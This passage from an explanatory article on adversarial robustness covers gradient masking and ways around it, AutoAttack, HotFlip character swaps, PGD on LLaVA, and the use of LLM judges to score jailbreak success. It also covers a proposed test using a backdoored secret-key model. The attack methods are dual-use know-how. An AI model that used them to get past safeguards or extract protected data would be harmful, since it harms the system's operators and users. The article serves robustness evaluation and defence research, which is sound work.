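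Rajhans and Khawarev then added Square Attack examples to the phishing training data. The retrained model's score rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under the Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. A researcher who had run only ZOO would have concluded that the retraining made the model weaker. The gain under the Square Attack should also be read with some caution, because the model had trained on examples from that attack.

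These are single runs on at most 300 test examples, and the attacks could produce combinations of features that no real web page or network connection has. The results therefore show that XGBoost is fragile as a mathematical function, but they don't show that a phisher could exploit it. They do clearly show that ZOO's failure was not evidence of robustness.

### How evaluation changed

Masked gradients had misled many researchers by 2018, when adaptive attacks broke seven of the nine ICLR defences. One common cause was a preprocessing step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel before classifying the image, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. The model's accuracy under FGSM is then the same as with no attack. An attacker can get around this, as Carlini and colleagues describe, by running the rounding as usual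 in the forward pass but treating it as if it did nothing in the backward pass. This gives an approximate gradient that is often good enough. For defences that make random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of those choices.

Carlini and colleagues also collected warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
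| One step succeeds more often than many | A multi-step attacker could take the same single step |
| An attack without gradients does better | An attacker with the parameters could run that attack too |
| Random search finds examples that the gradient attack missed | Those examples were in the allowed set all along |
| A larger budget gives fewer successes | The larger set contains the smaller one |
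| Accuracy stays above guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | The attacker can turn every image plain grey |

They recommend checking for the second sign image by image, because an average can hide it. For random search, they suggest a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. They also advise doubling the number of gradient steps to see whether the attack improves. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, but an attack on one defence needed a million.

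These signs can expose a bad evaluation, but a model that shows none of them may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, while some of the strongest defences do not satisfy all of them.

AutoAttack puts some of this advice into a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four fools the model. Attacks often succeed on different images. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 70, its accuracy is 60 per cent against each attack alone but only 30 per cent against the two combined. The Square Attack is partly a safeguard, since gradient masking does not affect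 it.

AutoAttack is a fixed test and cannot replace an adaptive attack, but it has made results much easier to compare. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, far above the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, but their model still misclassified more than a quarter of the test images.

### What an FGSM test can show

When FGSM fools a model, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the changed image and checking that the change is within the budget. The crudeness of the method doesn't affect this check. FGSM's error rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's worst-case error, as long as the changes leave the true labels intact.

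A failed FGSM attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because FGSM tries only one perturbation per image. For the collapsed CIFAR-10 network, FGSM gave an error rate of 13.3 per cent when the true rate was 100 per cent. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM to demonstrate the linearity of networks and never meant it as a strong test of robustness. They accept it as part of an evaluation, but not as the only attack.

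FGSM is still useful as a first check, since it takes one backward pass and can reveal a weak model before anyone runs PGD for hours. Comparing the two results can also expose mistakes in the stronger attack. When Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network on the UNSW-NB15 data, its average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM but 0.761 under 10 steps of PGD. They traced the problem to PGD's step size of 0.01. With steps of 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.679.

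PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 and could never use more than a third of the largest budget. FGSM always uses the whole budget. This difference is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that clipping kept PGD from reaching the edge of the allowed set when the budget was small. Clipping stops a feature at the edge, which is where FGSM puts it. Without the FGSM comparison, readers might have mistaken the PGD figure for the network's real robustness.

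## Do the same definitions work for language models?

Almost every model so far has returned one label from a fixed list. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes a text (the prompt) and writes another. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

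P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The definition by intent, which Carlini and colleagues also use, works unchanged for language models because it requires neither a label nor a small perturbation. Measuring robustness is harder because it requires a test for errors, a budget and a way to search within that budget.

### Answers without a correct label

If someone asks a model for the capital of France, a program can compare the answer with a reference. If they ask for advice, thousands of different answers may be acceptable and there is no single c(x). One way round this is to measure how much the output changes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness in general through

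max D( f(x), f(x') ) over all x' in S(x)

where f is the model, S(x) is the set of allowed inputs and D is a distance between outputs. For a classifier, D can be 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, which gives the prediction-change definition.

For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over answers, so comparing two single answers can mislead. If a model answers a question "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent of the time, two answers to the same prompt will disagree 48 per cent of the time. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore samples many answers to the original prompt to measure how much they vary, then checks whether answers to the altered prompt differ by more. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares the next-token probabilities directly, using a measure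 that is 0 when two distributions are identical.

Neither method measures meaning. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin with different tokens but give the same answer. A definition based on changes in the output also has the flaw that Wang and colleagues found in prediction change, because a model that gives the same bad answer to every prompt counts as perfectly robust.

Most researchers therefore ask whether the answer breaks a rule, for example a rule against harmful content, and use a second language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people, who rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four published judges agreed with the human verdict only 53 to 57 per cent of the time on average (the paper prints both figures), and a coin would manage 50. The sample was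 a hard one, because people rated only answers that another judge had already flagged. The judges would probably do better on a sample that included plain refusals. Even so, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.)

These errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts, and one attack in the study made up to 10,000 per request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If all 10,000 attempts produce harmless answers, the judge will still flag about ten of them, and a test that needs only one flagged answer will almost certainly count the attack as successful.

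*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's reported success rate for harmless answers that the judge flags as harmful. It multiplies the rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged answer. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers, because with a precision of 22 per cent and ten independent flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92 per cent.

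The human ratings also depend on a choice, because the raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply and ignored whether its answer was correct or would work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people without expert knowledge often cannot tell whether a harmful-looking answer is usable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness to attack depends heavily on the wording of its instructions and on which model is used as the judge.

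An FGSM error rate on images is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, but an attack success rate measured by an unreliable judge may not be. It can be too high if the judge counts failed attacks as successes, or too low if the attack misses inputs that would have worked or the judge misses successful attacks.

### What counts as a small change to text?

Text classifiers still assign labels, so only the perturbation budget needs a new definition. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level network that sorts news stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story changed the network's label from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent confidence.

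The attack could change at most 10 per cent of the characters, which is an ℓ0 budget, and could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. On average, it needed to change 4.18 per cent. People's median accuracy at identifying the topics fell from 87.49 per cent on the original stories to 85.71 per cent on the altered ones, so the changes mostly preserved the true labels.

Counting changes works less well for whole words, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review is a single change but reverses the correct label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads words, they required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar vector in the model (a cosine similarity above 0.8). They also did not replace very common words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, or 2 per cent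 of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. This could mean that the classifier was robust or that the rules were too strict, since vectors are an imperfect guide to meaning, as norms are to what people see.

An attack on a chatbot may have no original text to stay close to. Rando and colleagues explain that an image attack needs a norm to limit the change, because otherwise the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, which would prove nothing. A rule such as "never reveal a customer's password" applies to every prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, which Gilmer and colleagues call "unconstrained input". Some tests limit how unnatural the text may look, measured by how improbable it is under another language model. Others limit the attacker's effort, such as the number of queries or the computing time.

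Robustness under an effort budget depends on how the attacker searches, while robustness within ε does not. The worst perturbation within 8/255 is a fixed property of a model, even if nobody can find it. But a model that withstands 1,000 queries from one search method could fail on the first query from an attacker who already knew a bad prompt.

Researchers also lose a useful check for faulty attacks when they move from images to language models. An attack on images that fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text, so such a failure doesn't show that the test is faulty.

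### The gradient of a swap

FGSM runs into trouble with text because characters and tokens are discrete. Take an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c, and represent each letter by a list with a single 1, so that a is (1, 0, 0). This is called a one-hot vector. Suppose the text has an a at some position and the gradient of the loss there is

g = (0.2, 0.9, −0.4)

With ε = 0.1, FGSM would give (1.1, 0.1, −0.1), which doesn't represent any letter. Rounding to the nearest letter gives "a" again, much as saving an image erases a change of less than half a grey level.

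HotFlip keeps the linear approximation but considers only changes that lead to real text. Swapping a for b adds the vector v = (−1, 1, 0), so the estimated change in the loss is

g·v = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

For a swap to c, the estimate is −0.6, so the attacker chooses b. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps. Testing each would take 13,800 forward passes, but one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all of them. The method solves the linearised problem exactly for a budget of one swap, as FGSM does for an ℓ∞ budget.

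Most language models first replace each token with a list of learned numbers, its embedding e. By the chain rule, the estimate is then

(e_new − e_old) · ∇_e J

or the gradient times the difference between the two vectors. Researchers use this formula for more than attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a version that picks word swaps to make a model's written reasoning less useful to someone training a copy on it. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each of N tokens contributes to a reward, which takes one backward pass instead of N forward passes.

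The estimate is less reliable for token swaps than for pixel changes because a swap can't be made smaller. The linear approximation's error is at most (β/2)‖δ‖₂², where β limits how fast the gradient changes. An attacker on images can shrink this bound by making δ shorter, at least until rounding interferes. A one-hot swap changes one value from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, like turning one pixel black and another white, so δ always has length √2 and the bound is always β.

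Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from one token to another changes the loss by 2t − 3t². The slope at the start is 2, so the linear estimate of the change is 2t. At t = 0.1 the estimate is 0.2, close to the true change of 0.17. At t = 1 the estimate is an increase of 2, but the loss actually falls by 1. An attacker changing an image could stop at t = 0.1, but an attacker changing text can only choose 0 or 1. Training doesn't ensure that the loss is smooth between two tokens, because it includes no inputs from there.

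Ebrahimi and colleagues do not measure the error of their estimates, but they show how far one character swap can move a word's internal representation. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest. Replacing a token only with close neighbours, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* does, makes each change smaller but rules out most swaps.

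Recomputing the gradient helps, as it does for images. HotFlip's full attack makes one swap at a time, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the ten most promising partial results. For training, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a faster version that chooses all the swaps from a single gradient. The table shows how well networks trained in different ways resisted the full attack.

| Training | Error on ordinary stories | Attack success |
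|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With gradient-based noise on character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With fast HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The noise in the third row stays within a norm budget, so the math of FGSM applies to it directly. But the noisy vectors don't correspond to real characters, and training on them protected the network less than training on real swaps. Even the network in the last row failed more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to using a weaker attack in training than in the test.

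Rando and colleagues describe gradient-based searches over text for large language models as inefficient and close to random search, and say that people still find worse failures by hand. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had already found failures by brute force that the automated attacks missed, and warned that a failed text attack does not prove a model is robust.

### Models that also accept images

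Many language models now accept pictures along with text, and for the pictures the earlier definitions apply almost unchanged. LLaVA, an openly available model, uses an image encoder called CLIP to turn a picture into vectors that the language model reads like tokens. Every step from the pixels to the answer is differentiable. With prompt p and reference answer y, the attacker's problem is

maximise −Σ ln P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x + δ, p) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

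This is the FGSM problem with the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the answer. The step ε sign(g) still gives a valid picture after clipping, and ε = 8/255 means the same as it does for a classifier.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) attacked a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model in this way, using a 100-step version of PGD on 500 pictures from each dataset. The table gives the model's average accuracy on questions about pictures and its average caption score, which measures how closely its captions match those people wrote.

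| Attack | Budget | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.55% | 100.34 |
| PGD, one reference answer | 4/255 | 14.04% | 9.58 |
| PGD, one reference answer | 8/255 | 12.48% | 5.06 |
| Several PGD runs, several reference answers | 8/255 | 0% | 1.09 |

The last two rows have the same budget, so the 12.48 per cent came from a weak attack. On one of the four question datasets, accuracy under the weaker attack rose from 6.20 to 6.52 per cent when the budget doubled, which also suggests that the attack was weak. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with the standard encoder fails almost completely at 8/255.

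Adversarial training of the standard model lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 36.5 per cent and left its accuracy under the strongest attack at zero. Malik and colleagues then started from an encoder that others had trained on adversarial examples. They left it unchanged and adversarially trained only the language model and the layers that connect it to the encoder. Accuracy was then 49.4 per cent on unaltered pictures and 30.2 per cent under the strongest attack. Updating the encoder as well made the model less robust to strong attacks. LLaVA is small by current standards, so these results may not hold for larger models. But the test is easy to repeat on any model with public parameters, because it has a stated budget and reference answers and needs no judge.

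### Measurable tests or realistic ones?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, in a paper whose 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Robustness to small pixel changes was still unsolved after a decade of work, even though researchers had agreed on the budget and on what counted as an error. Tests of language models often lack agreement on both. Companies may also change a model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

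Schwinn and colleagues see a similar problem and propose that researchers separate two questions that current tests mix, namely what a model should do and whether it keeps doing it under attack. For instance, some benchmarks count copying protected text as a failure of robustness, although some models copy it without any attack because their makers never trained them not to. A simpler test could use a short program, rather than a judge, to check for words on a fixed list.

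They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a particular hidden phrase, and then measuring whether an attack can obtain the key. The researchers would know that a successful input exists, which they usually don't know even in image tests, so they could attribute any failure to the attack.

The argument for looser tests is that attackers will not limit themselves to attacks that fit a convenient definition. Schwinn and colleagues concede that a real attacker faces a whole system, with filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of users, and that good results on a simplified task can give false confidence. People have found weaknesses by hand that automated attacks missed. Many future uses of language models will have no formal definition of failure, and someone has to look for problems there first. Rando and colleagues consider another objection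 to their own argument, that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security.

The image results partly support this case, since training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations. A loose test can also answer a narrow question, such as whether a deployed system will give away a password. If a person reads the output and confirms that it did, the system has failed, whatever budget the tester used. Rando and colleagues accept such demonstrations when the harm is clear and immediate.

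Loose tests are much less useful for showing that one defence is better than another, or that a model has improved. These comparisons need the same attacks, limits and standard of success on both sides, and a judge that is barely more accurate than chance cannot apply a consistent standard. Schwinn and colleagues' narrow tasks are better suited to them. Rando and colleagues also recommend such tasks for scientific work, arguing that researchers who cannot solve a well-defined problem are unlikely to solve a vague one.
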